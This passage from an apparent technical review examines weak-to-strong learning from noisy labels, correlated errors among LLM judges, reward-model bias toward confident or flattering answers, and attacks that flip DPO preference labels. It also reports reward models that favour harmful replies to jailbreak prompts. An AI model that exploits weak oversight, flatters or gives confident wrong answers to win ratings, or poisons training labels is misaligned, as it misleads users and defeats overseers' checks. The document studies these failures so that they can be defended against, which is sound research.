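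To see whether the errors depended on the image, Wei and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters of similar images. The mix of wrong labels varied between clusters of the same class, and a comparison with simulated class-dependent errors gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars in CIFAR-100N, a wrong label was more common than the right one, so each class as a whole was past the breakdown value. But some recorded errors are debatable. Several images officially labeled "flatfish" show a man holding a flatfish, and the workers chose "man".

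Human errors were also harder to learn from than simulated ones. A standard network trained on one worker's CIFAR-10 labels was 4.5 to 6 points less accurate than the same network trained on simulated class-dependent errors at the same rates. The difference was 9 points with the deliberately bad labels, but only about 1 point on CIFAR-100. But one method designed for noisy labels did slightly better with the human errors on CIFAR-10.

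The published accuracies also show whether students improved on the people who labelled their data. The table compares Wei and colleagues' ResNet-34 with Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier, which uses features from DINOv2, a model pretrained on unlabelled images. Gains are in percentage points. Label errors were measured on the training images and student errors on the test images.

| Human labels | Error of the labels | Gain of the ResNet-34 | Gain of the linear classifier on DINOv2 |
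|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 9.0% | −3.2 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.2% | 2.3 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, deliberately bad set | 40.2% | 17.9 | 35.9 |
| CIFAR-100N, one worker | 40.2% | −4.3 | 23.4 |

The linear classifier is closer to a weak-to-strong student, because it starts from a capable pretrained model. Copying label errors does not explain all of the ResNet-34's losses, since it misclassifies 7% of CIFAR-10 images and 23% of CIFAR-100 images even when trained on true labels. But Zhu and colleagues also found that a network trained in full became steadily less accurate as label noise rose, while linear classifiers on three different sets of pretrained features lost very little accuracy.

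They also estimated how much of the data was past the breakdown value by comparing the predictions of two linear classifiers, one trained on true labels and the other on the deliberately bad human labels. Although 40% of those human labels are wrong, they conjecture that the most likely human label differs from the true one on at most 4% of images. This would explain why the linear student's error was only 4.3%.

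Human labels with known errors are scarce, so researchers often simulate them. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) degrades images with blur, frost and other effects and has four models label the results. It compares these labels with CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels per image, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With about 10% of labels wrong, the distance was 0.13 for light frost and 0.18 for an older benchmark in which imperfect models label undamaged images. With nearly half the labels wrong, it was 0.49 for strongly reduced contrast and 0.74 for the older benchmark. The distance grows with the error rate, so simulated labels can be close to human ones partly because few of them are wrong.

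Two sets of labels with the same error rate can also be very different to learn from. Islam and colleagues tested Co-Teaching, a training method that discards examples whose labels are hard to fit because it assumes those labels are wrong. It reached 66% accuracy on the older benchmark, where 48% of labels were wrong, but only 45% on labels from images with added random noise, where 49% were wrong. Many of the wrong labels in the second set were "frog", which made them easy to learn and therefore hard to detect. The accuracy of plain training differed much less, at 63% and 61%.

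Language models now do much of the text labelling that people used to do. Studies reviewed in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) found that they can match or outperform crowdworkers on fairly objective tasks, such as finding names in a passage. But their remaining errors are systematic. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compares models' labels for YouTube replies with manual ones. A consistent bias affecting all but the easiest 20% of replies explained the models' answers better than random deviations from the manual labels did. Choosing the model with the best F-score did not reduce this bias.

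*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that a model may consistently misclassify certain topics, or do worse on particular styles of writing or on text by particular groups of people. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that each model tends to have its own pattern of errors, so the choice of model can change the conclusions of a study that relies on its labels. A student can easily recognise a topic or a style, so it could learn the wrong answer for examples that share one. Whether it does depends on the teacher's error rate within each group, which overall accuracy does not show.

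### Teachers that always make the same mistakes

Lang and colleagues object to describing a model's errors as noise at all. A rule, or a network that always gives its most likely answer, labels the same input the same way every time, so its error rate on any given input is either 0 or 1. This rules out uniform and class-dependent flips, and Lang and colleagues argue that it makes even the input-dependent model a poor fit. A language model that samples its answers at random is an exception, because it can label the same input differently from one run to the next.

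Taken literally, this means every mislabelled example is past the breakdown value. A student that could tell all examples apart would copy the teacher exactly, so its gain would be zero.

Real students treat many examples alike, so errors that the teacher repeats every time can act like random noise. Suppose a student has to give the same answer to a hundred positive reviews, and the teacher mislabels ten of them. The student fits the labels best by calling all hundred positive, which is correct. This holds whether the teacher mislabels ten reviews at random or the same ten every time.

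What matters, then, is which distinctions the student can make. In the earlier example with two groups, suppose the teacher's mistakes are all fixed:

- A student that can tell apart only the two groups has an error of 10%, as before.
- If the student can also recognise which examples in the small group the teacher gets wrong, its error falls to 6%, because it now gets the rest of that group right.
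- If it can recognise the teacher's mistakes in the large group as well, its error rises to 15%, the same as the teacher's.

So a more capable student may do better or worse, depending on what its extra capacity lets it distinguish.

Some fixed errors are easier to filter out than others. In the linear regression model of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), part of the teacher's error comes from random variation in its training data. Much of this error lies in directions where the true signal is weak, and the student suppresses it. The student can't make up for features the teacher lacks, because the teacher's labels contain no information about them. These missing features limit how well the student can perform, even if it could have learned the missing part of the signal from true labels.

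*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion for random-feature models trained with a penalty on large weights. In some cases, the student's error falls at the best possible rate as the amount of data grows, even though the teacher's error doesn't fall at all. The two results are probably compatible, because a teacher can fail to improve for reasons other than missing features, such as continuing to fit the noise in its training data.

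Even when nothing is random, the teacher's labels may not show whether the student will improve on the teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two possible truths that differ only in the sign of one component, which the teacher can't represent. The teacher is the best its features allow, and it gives the same labels under both truths, with a squared error of 5. The student's error is about 4.8 under one truth and 7.5 under the other. Any method that predicts without true labels whether the student will improve on the teacher is wrong at least half the time under one of the two truths, even if the teacher's error is known.

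## When supervisors share their mistakes

If one supervisor is usually wrong about some kind of example, adding others that are wrong about different kinds may help. Comparing their votes also makes it possible to estimate each supervisor's accuracy without clean labels. Both benefits depend on the supervisors making mistakes independently, which language models generally don't. A related problem arises when the student shares its supervisor's mistakes, because it then has less information to correct them with.

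### Accuracy from agreement alone

A label model infers how accurate each supervisor is from how often the supervisors agree. Dawid and Skene proposed the classic method in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true labels, estimates each supervisor's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Ratner and colleagues apply the same idea to hand-written rules. Under their assumptions, the estimated accuracies improve with more unlabelled examples at the same rate as ordinary training improves with more labelled ones.

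The main assumption is conditional independence, which means that once we know an example's true label, one supervisor's vote doesn't help us predict another's. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) show in *Fast and Three-rious* that, under this assumption, three supervisors are enough and a short formula can replace the repeated guessing.

Suppose the two classes are equally common, the labels are +1 and −1, and each supervisor errs equally often on both classes. Let a₁ = 2p₁ − 1, where p₁ is the first supervisor's accuracy, so a₁ is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect supervisor. Then a₁ equals the average product of the first supervisor's label and the true label. Let M₁₂ be the average product of the first two supervisors' labels, which we can compute without the true labels.

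1. The true label squared is always 1, so the product of two supervisors' labels doesn't change if we multiply each of them by the true label.
2. If the mistakes are independent, the average of that product is the product of the averages. This gives M₁₂ = a₁a₂, and likewise M₁₃ = a₁a₃ and M₂₃ = a₂a₃.
3. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves a₁² = M₁₂ × M₁₃ / M₂₃.

The formula does not determine the sign of a₁, because three supervisors who are each wrong 70% of the time agree with each other as often as three who are each right 70% of the time. Fu and colleagues therefore assume that supervisors are better than chance on average.

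### What copying does to the estimates

Suppose three supervisors are each 70% accurate, so that every a is 0.4. If they are independent, every M is 0.16 and the formula correctly returns 70%. Now suppose the first two give a common answer on half the examples, perhaps because they learned from the same source, and that this answer is also right 70% of the time. Everyone's accuracy is unchanged, but M₁₂ rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58, and the formula now returns about 88% for the first two supervisors and about 60% for the third. The first two estimates are too high because the formula attributes all agreement to accuracy, and the third is too low because that supervisor agrees with the other two less often than they agree with each other.

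| Share of examples with a common answer | Estimated accuracy of the first two | Estimated accuracy of the third | Actual accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 78.4% |
| 10% | 74.7% | 66.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 88.1% | 60.5% | 74.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 58.0% | 70.0% |

Shared mistakes affect a majority vote less. It gradually loses its advantage over a single supervisor, but it doesn't estimate which supervisors are reliable. Those estimates have a low breakdown value. If the third supervisor is 80% accurate and the other two are 70% accurate, the formula ranks the third last once one of the 70% supervisors copies the other on more than about 10% of examples. All calculations for hypothetical supervisors in this section are original to this reference.

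With three supervisors and half the answers copied, the label model still outputs the majority's answer but greatly overestimates the probability that it is right. When the first two supervisors outvote the third, the model gives their answer a 97% chance of being right, but the true figure is 57%. Ratner and colleagues train their student on these probabilities, so the student would treat labels little better than a coin toss as nearly certain.

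With more supervisors, the chosen labels can change too. Fu and colleagues average the accuracy estimate for each supervisor over all groups of three. Suppose five supervisors are each 70% accurate and two of them share half their answers. The estimated weights then let that pair outvote the other three, although the three are right in 81% of such splits.

No amount of unlabelled data would reveal the copying among three supervisors, because independent supervisors with accuracies of 88%, 88% and 60% would produce every combination of votes exactly as often as these three do. A fourth supervisor helps, because different groups of three then give different estimates of the same supervisor's accuracy.

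However, adding more supervisors does not expose a misconception that they all share. Suppose people judge a chatbot's answers by how confident they sound, and the more confident answer is the better one 80% of the time. If each person correctly identifies the more confident answer 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, each is 74% accurate at picking the better answer. The label model estimates that each is 90% accurate, and every consistency check passes, because the votes are independent given which answer sounds more confident. With enough people, the label model assigns near-certainty to the combined label, which is still right only 80% of the time.

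Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, prove a similar limit for pairs of claims where exactly one is true. If two models both accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But if both accept the same claim and reject the other, without labels we cannot tell whether they are both right or both wrong.

### Models that allow for dependence

Some label models replace the assumption that all supervisors are independent with the assumption that a list of their dependencies is complete. Ratner and colleagues let users list the rules that depend on each other, for instance because one rule corrects another's mistakes. Fu and colleagues take such a list from the user or estimate it from the votes, but their basic formula still works only if each supervisor belongs to a group of three that are mutually independent given the truth.

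In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) learn a connection strength for every pair of supervisors without using true labels. Six language models judged whether passages answered questions, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were correct. The most flexible version of their method was 90%, 79% and 68% accurate on these tasks, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumed independence.

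In that version, the connections between judges can differ between the two classes, so the judges' agreement can be evidence of the class. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case in which every judge is better than chance, but nearly all of them sometimes switch to the wrong answer together, and only on positive examples. A vote that assumes independence keeps making these mistakes however many judges it has. A rule that accounts for the pattern can treat near-unanimity as a sign of a positive example, whichever way the judges vote.

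This approach assumes that connections between pairs capture all the dependence. It also needs enough supervisors. With three, the flexible version has 13 unknowns, but the votes supply only seven independent frequencies. It takes five supervisors to supply as many frequencies as unknowns, and even that doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The theoretical results also apply to a rule that is given the true connections, not one that has to learn them. If all the supervisors judge by tone, a model with no connections fits the votes perfectly, so learning dependencies does not help.

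*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) bounds the accuracy of a classifier trained on such labels instead of estimating it exactly, but the bounds still rely on the label model being correct.

### How independent language models are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard of truth was the majority answer of 100 people. On the main dataset of 1,000 examples, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

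9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, almost the same as the best single judge, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method was slightly less accurate than the majority vote, at 70.7%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.98% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues used the same method to estimate a ceiling on how often two models accept the same false claim. For about two thirds of model pairs judging film reviews, the actual rate exceeded this ceiling.

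An overall correlation between supervisors' errors does not by itself refute conditional independence. If two supervisors each err on 10% of negative examples and 40% of positive ones, independently within each class, their errors still have an overall correlation of 0.12. But Kohli also found correlated errors within each of the three classes, and Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation only on false claims, so both results are direct evidence against conditional independence.

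The cause of the correlated errors is less clear. Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the main dataset's shortfall from 94%, or 13.5% with a finer measure. These figures could understate the role of difficulty, because some examples may be hard for models even when people agree on them. The cause makes no difference to a label model. Suppose supervisors are 90% accurate on the easy half of the examples and guess on the rest. Their average accuracy is 70%, but the three-supervisor formula gives 78%, even if no supervisor copies another.

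Part of the correlation may also come from the test format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined 24 models on multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Such a preference probably doesn't explain Kohli's result, since reversing the label order barely changed it.

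Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. The reason is that

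share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time would both be wrong on 4% of claims even with no correlation.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are more independent, with ten annotators worth four to six independent votes. This comparison favours people because the same annotators' majority answer is taken as the truth, so a mistake that most of them make isn't counted.

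### Mistakes the student shares with its teacher

To test whether students improve more when their teachers are wrong about different things, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a measure of similarity:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. With two options, a teacher that is 70% accurate and a student that is 60% accurate have a chance agreement of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. If they agree on 77% of examples, their similarity is (0.77 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.5. Only the chance agreement requires true labels to compute.

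At a similarity of 0, these two models are both wrong on 12% of examples, so a student that picked the right answer whenever either model gave it would reach 88%. At a similarity of 0.5, they are both wrong on 23.5%, and the same student would reach only 76.5%. Real students combine the two models' answers less well, although they can also learn to answer some questions that both models initially got wrong.

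The experiment paired four teachers of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, on 15 language tasks. Greater similarity between teacher and student was strongly associated with less improvement (correlation −0.85). Improvement is measured from the student's own starting accuracy, not from the teacher's accuracy. On average, students rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, finishing 3.3 points above the teachers' 79.2%.

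Much of the −0.85 correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. A student that starts far behind its teacher has more room to improve, and the two cannot be very similar because they must often disagree. Controlling for this difference reduces the correlation to −0.35. Similarity then accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement, compared with 72% of all variation before the adjustment. The 180 training runs also reuse seven models and 15 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would.

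More direct evidence comes from comparing the weakly trained student with a copy trained on true labels. On questions that the teacher got right and the copy got wrong, the student answered 42% correctly, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed on by the teacher. On questions that the copy got right and the teacher got wrong, the student answered 72% correctly. The student therefore drew on both its own pretraining and the teacher's labels.

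None of this tests the co-training assumption that the teacher's mistakes are unrelated, within each class, to the features the student uses. The similarity measure compares answers before weak training and pools the classes. A student may initially disagree with its teacher's mistakes and still learn them if its features make them easy to recognise. Low similarity is therefore a reason to expect more improvement but does not show that the assumption holds. The paper says that establishing causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

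The share of the teacher's mistakes that the trained student repeats is more relevant. It bounds the student's error, as "What can be concluded without the assumptions" explains.

### Whether errors are growing more alike

More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, which matters if similarity limits improvement. The same paper found this among 130 models on two benchmarks, even though it compared only models from different developers. Using different data, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after adjusting for whether the models came from the same company. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another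 leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone who doesn't know the right one. As models improve, a larger share of the questions they still get wrong may have such tempting answers or mistaken official answers. The first paper found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Both studies compare weaker and stronger models available by early 2025, so they don't establish that the trend has continued.

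Later results show that models still agree strongly when they are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

There is less evidence about mistakes that people and models share. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. They report that human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on predicting the results of social science experiments. The first figure probably overstates how far people and models share misconceptions. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question because neither can foresee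 the outcome have perfectly correlated errors, though they share no misconception.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model's errors differ from people's by changing its instructions. The correlation between the errors turned negative only when they asked the model to reason against the expected view about the experiments. This raised the model's error by about a quarter, but combining its new predictions with the human ones gave a slightly lower error than combining its original predictions with them.

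## When human preferences do not follow the assumed choice model

In most of the examples so far, each label was either right or wrong. Chatbots learn largely from another kind of label, a person's choice between two answers. People sometimes choose carelessly or let style sway them, and they disagree about what makes an answer good. The usual model of such choices treats all of this as random error around one shared standard.

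### From comparisons to a reward model

A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. From many such choices, a reward model learns to give each answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Under this model, an answer is chosen 50% of the time when its reward equals the other answer's, 73% when its reward is higher by 1, 88% when higher by 2 and 95% when higher by 3. Training fits the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. The chatbot is then trained to produce answers with high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and computes rewards from the chatbot's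 own probabilities, relative to those before this training, but it relies on the same choice model.

Bradley–Terry builds in three assumptions:

- All raters judge by the same reward, so any disagreement is an error.
- Errors are most common when two answers are close in quality, and the better answer always gets more than half of the votes.
- Judgements are independent, so a rater who makes an unusual choice is no more likely than anyone else to make another.

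If all three hold, the error rate depends on the input but stays below one half, and a flexible student with enough comparisons learns the right order. One can also test the model without clean labels, because it implies that if A gets 73% of the votes against B, and B gets 73% against C, then A gets 88% against C.

### What agreement between raters shows

In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons. If all comparisons were equally hard, each rater would side with the majority about 89% of the time. But raters who were unanimous on 60% of the comparisons and evenly split on the rest would also agree 80% of the time. (The calculations for hypothetical raters and answers in this section are this reference's own.)

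Some disagreement is labelling error. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people without AI tools relabelled comparisons from a human-verified dataset and matched the verified labels 76% to 81% of the time. Language models guided by human judgements matched them 77% to 87% of the time, and 84% to 93% when they also retrieved relevant examples. The advantage was largest on objective tasks, where tools help with checking facts.

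Other disagreements have no correct resolution. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data typically have no true label, because annotators may legitimately want different things. A 60–40 vote for answer A can therefore have three different causes.

| Cause of the 60–40 vote | What the majority picks | How to recognise the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random error: everyone prefers A, but people often slip | The better answer | Raters contradict themselves when they judge the pair again |
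| Systematic bias: B is better, but A sounds more confident | The worse answer | Raters repeat their choices, but careful checking changes them |
| Real disagreement: 60% want A and 40% want B | The more popular answer | Raters repeat their choices even after careful checking |

The rate at which people agree with each other cannot distinguish the first cause from the third. If every rater chooses A with probability 0.6, two judgements match 52% of the time, whether they come from two people or from the same person twice. If 60% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, two people still agree 52% of the time, but each person always repeats their own earlier choice. Asking raters to judge some pairs twice therefore tests the assumption of a shared reward.

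When people really disagree, no single number describes the student's gain over its teacher. If 60% of people prefer A, a student that always picks A is right for them and wrong for the rest, so it may improve on its teacher for one group and do worse for the other. The result then depends partly on who the raters are. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. High agreement among labellers chosen this way is little evidence of what other people prefer.

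Lasting differences between raters also violate independence. Suppose 50 people make 200 comparisons each to estimate how often people choose the more confident answer. If two choices by the same person have a correlation of only 0.05, the 10,000 comparisons give about as much information as 900 independent ones. Replacing people with language models doesn't solve this. Models in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but they may agree because they share a bias.

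### Long, confident or flattering answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may prefer a longer response because it seems more helpful, or a confident one even when it is wrong. Such a bias breaks the assumption that errors occur mainly on close pairs. Suppose raters act as if the more confident answer had 1.5 extra points of reward. If the less confident answer is better by 1 point, only 38% of raters choose it. Most raters choose the worse answer whenever the less confident one is better by less than 1.5 points.

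The Bradley–Terry model can still fit these votes perfectly by adding 1.5 points to the reward of confident answers, so a test of fit would not detect a problem. The same would be true of flattery if raters gave it a constant bonus.

A reward model may also spread a bias to cases where the raters did not show it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if many preferred answers are detailed or polite, the model may reward these features even where they are irrelevant.

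An experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can amplify a small but consistent preference. A Llama model with three billion parameters wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer on average. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81. When both answers in each pair had three headings, training hardly changed the number. The preference was artificial and perfectly consistent, so the experiment does not measure how biased raters are.

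### A mild majority against a strong minority

Suppose 60% of raters find answer A slightly better than B, by 1 point, and 40% find B much better, by 10 points. If every rater votes for the answer they prefer, A gets 60% of the votes, and its fitted reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Averaged over the raters, though, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points. B has the higher average whenever the minority's preference is more than 1.5 times as strong as the majority's, but the votes would be the same whatever that ratio was.

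Random errors make people's choices partly reflect how strongly they prefer an option, because people with weak preferences make more errors. If each group follows Bradley–Terry with its own rewards, the majority chooses A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost never does. A's share of the choices falls to 44%, so the model ranks B first. But this effect is limited, because even the strongest preference can only make a rater choose B every time. If the majority chooses A more than five times in six, A wins however strongly the minority prefers B.

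*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Here the hidden context is the rater's identity. In the paper's own example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users have high incomes. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less, which greatly harms the minority who need them.

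They prove in their main theorem that, in general, a model fitted to unlimited comparisons between answers chosen uniformly at random ranks each answer by its average share of the votes against all other answers, a voting rule called the Borda count. This happens because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average share matches its observed one, apart from a small correction for a penalty on large scores. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average vote share.

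The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60% of raters rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A gets 60% of the votes against B. But B's average share across its two comparisons is 70%, because everyone prefers it to C, while A's is 60%. The fitted model ranks B first and predicts that 58% of raters would choose it over A, whereas a model fitted without C would rank A first.

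In practice, results also depend on which comparisons the data contain. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same dataset. The models' accuracy depended on both the size of the reward differences and how well the training comparisons connected to those in the test.

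Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted ranking matches average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition. The mild-majority example violates the same-distribution requirement because opinions of B vary much more than opinions of A. In general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The identified set for the difference in average utility then contains both positive and negative values. Numerical ratings could determine the sign of this difference if they reliably measured the strength of preferences, but Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that following the people with the most extreme preferences can also be dangerous.

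Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A model trained on both halves has no input indicating which standard applied to a comparison. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts, compared with 52% for the model trained only on helpfulness and 4% for the one trained only on harmlessness.

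To detect the hidden context, they trained models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. A second version gave lower percentages in the same order. Choosing answers by the low end of that version's range cut the jailbreak rate from 32% to 13% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. The method also assumes that the scores of the two answers are independent draws, although one rater's tastes affect both.

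### Guarantees under random flips

Most theory about noisy preferences assumes a shared reward and choices that sometimes flip at random. *ROPO* (2024) shows that if every choice flips with the same probability η, below one half, DPO learns preferences that are too weak. A preference probability P moves towards one half by 2η|P − 1/2|. If 20% of choices flip, a 90% preference becomes 74%.

Uniform label flips shrink every average vote share towards one half by the same factor, so the Borda ranking stays the same. This may be why random flips often do little damage. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L, a Google model, was 83.0% with 10% of the labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%.

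Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the strength of the preferences as well. If the flip rate ε is known, they replace the usual loss with

[(1 − ε) × loss for the observed choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the unflipped choices. With n comparisons and d adjustable parameters, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is then at most of order

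[1/(1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n).

As with random flips in classification, the method needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. The guarantee also requires that choices follow Bradley–Terry before the flips, that the model be log-linear (as when training only the last layer of a network), and that the answers in the data cover all of the model's features. For a full neural network, the bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data.

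The same correction works for reward models. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the comparisons flipped, and used a sentiment model to score the results. With DPO, the average reward was 0.99 with the correction and 0.88 without it. When they trained a separate reward model instead of using DPO, the average was 0.94 with the correction and 0.78 without it.

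In practice, we have to estimate the flip rate. If the estimate is too low, the learned preferences are too weak but keep their order. An estimate that is too high is worse because the corrected target can exceed 100%, and training then pushes the two scores apart without limit. For example, if the true rate is 10% and we assume 30%, the correction turns an 80% preference into a target of 110%.

Random mistakes in the test labels cannot explain the low PGR that Burns and colleagues found in reward modelling. Such mistakes shrink the student's and the ceiling model's measured leads over the teacher by the same factor, so the PGR stays the same. The PGR can still be uninformative when the ceiling model's lead is tiny. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 1,537.5% on one preference dataset, which means that the ceiling model, trained on human labels,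 was barely ahead of the teacher.

### Flips that depend on the content

Correcting for the average flip rate can make matters worse when the rate varies. In the earlier example, a large group has an error rate of 10% and a small one has 60%, for an average of 15%. In the small group, a true preference of 90% appears in the data as 42%. Correcting for 15% flips lowers it to 39%, so the model is more confident in the wrong answer than it would be without the correction.

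A reward model can also fail when every flip rate is below one half, because it must give each answer a single score. Suppose raters choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 90% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, which is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. If only the choices between A and C are flipped, the fitted model ranks B above A once the flip rate exceeds 15%. The breakdown value for a group of comparisons can therefore be far below one half, the value for a flexible classifier.

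In the mildest case, people make more errors on close pairs, as Bradley–Terry already predicts. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulated such errors and found its methods robust to them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested a harsher case. They scored each comparison on features such as the length of the answers and flipped every one that scored above a threshold, so the same kinds of comparison were always wrong. The table gives a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unflipped test comparisons from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset.

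| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Correction for a uniform flip rate (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Flip rate estimated for each comparison (Xu, Ye and colleagues) | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

At 40%, the uniform correction did worse than guessing. The quality of the chatbot's own answers fell less on this dataset, where ordinary DPO's win rate against the model from before preference training dropped only from 67% to 64%. On a second dataset, that win rate dropped from 87% to 27%.

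The third method fits a flip probability for each comparison along with the preferences. Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that it finds the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and the right flip probabilities if the preferences are correct. Neither theorem shows that it can learn both at once. A 60% vote is compatible with a true preference of 60% and no flips, with 90% and a flip rate of 37.5%, or with 10% and a flip rate of 62.5%. Distinguishing these cases requires assumptions about how flips depend on the features. In the experiment, the researchers restricted the method to the lengths of the answers, to imitate a mismatch between its model of the flips and the process that produces them. The model and the process were both still logistic, however, so the mismatch was limited.

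The method also cannot represent the most familiar bias, a preference for longer answers. A rater with this bias makes mistakes mainly when the shorter answer is better, but the estimated flip probability can depend on how much the two answers differ in length, not on which one is longer.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a guarantee without modelling the flips. It covers up to K flipped comparisons out of N, even if an attacker chooses them. The section "When a fraction of the data is corrupted" treats this kind of worst case more generally. For log-linear models, flipping a comparison shifts its contribution to the training gradient by a fixed amount, which depends only on the features of the two answers. One can therefore compute the possible harm in advance and drop the K comparisons that could do the most harm.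 If training stays within a bounded region, the result stays within a fixed distance of DPO on the unflipped data, however long training lasts.

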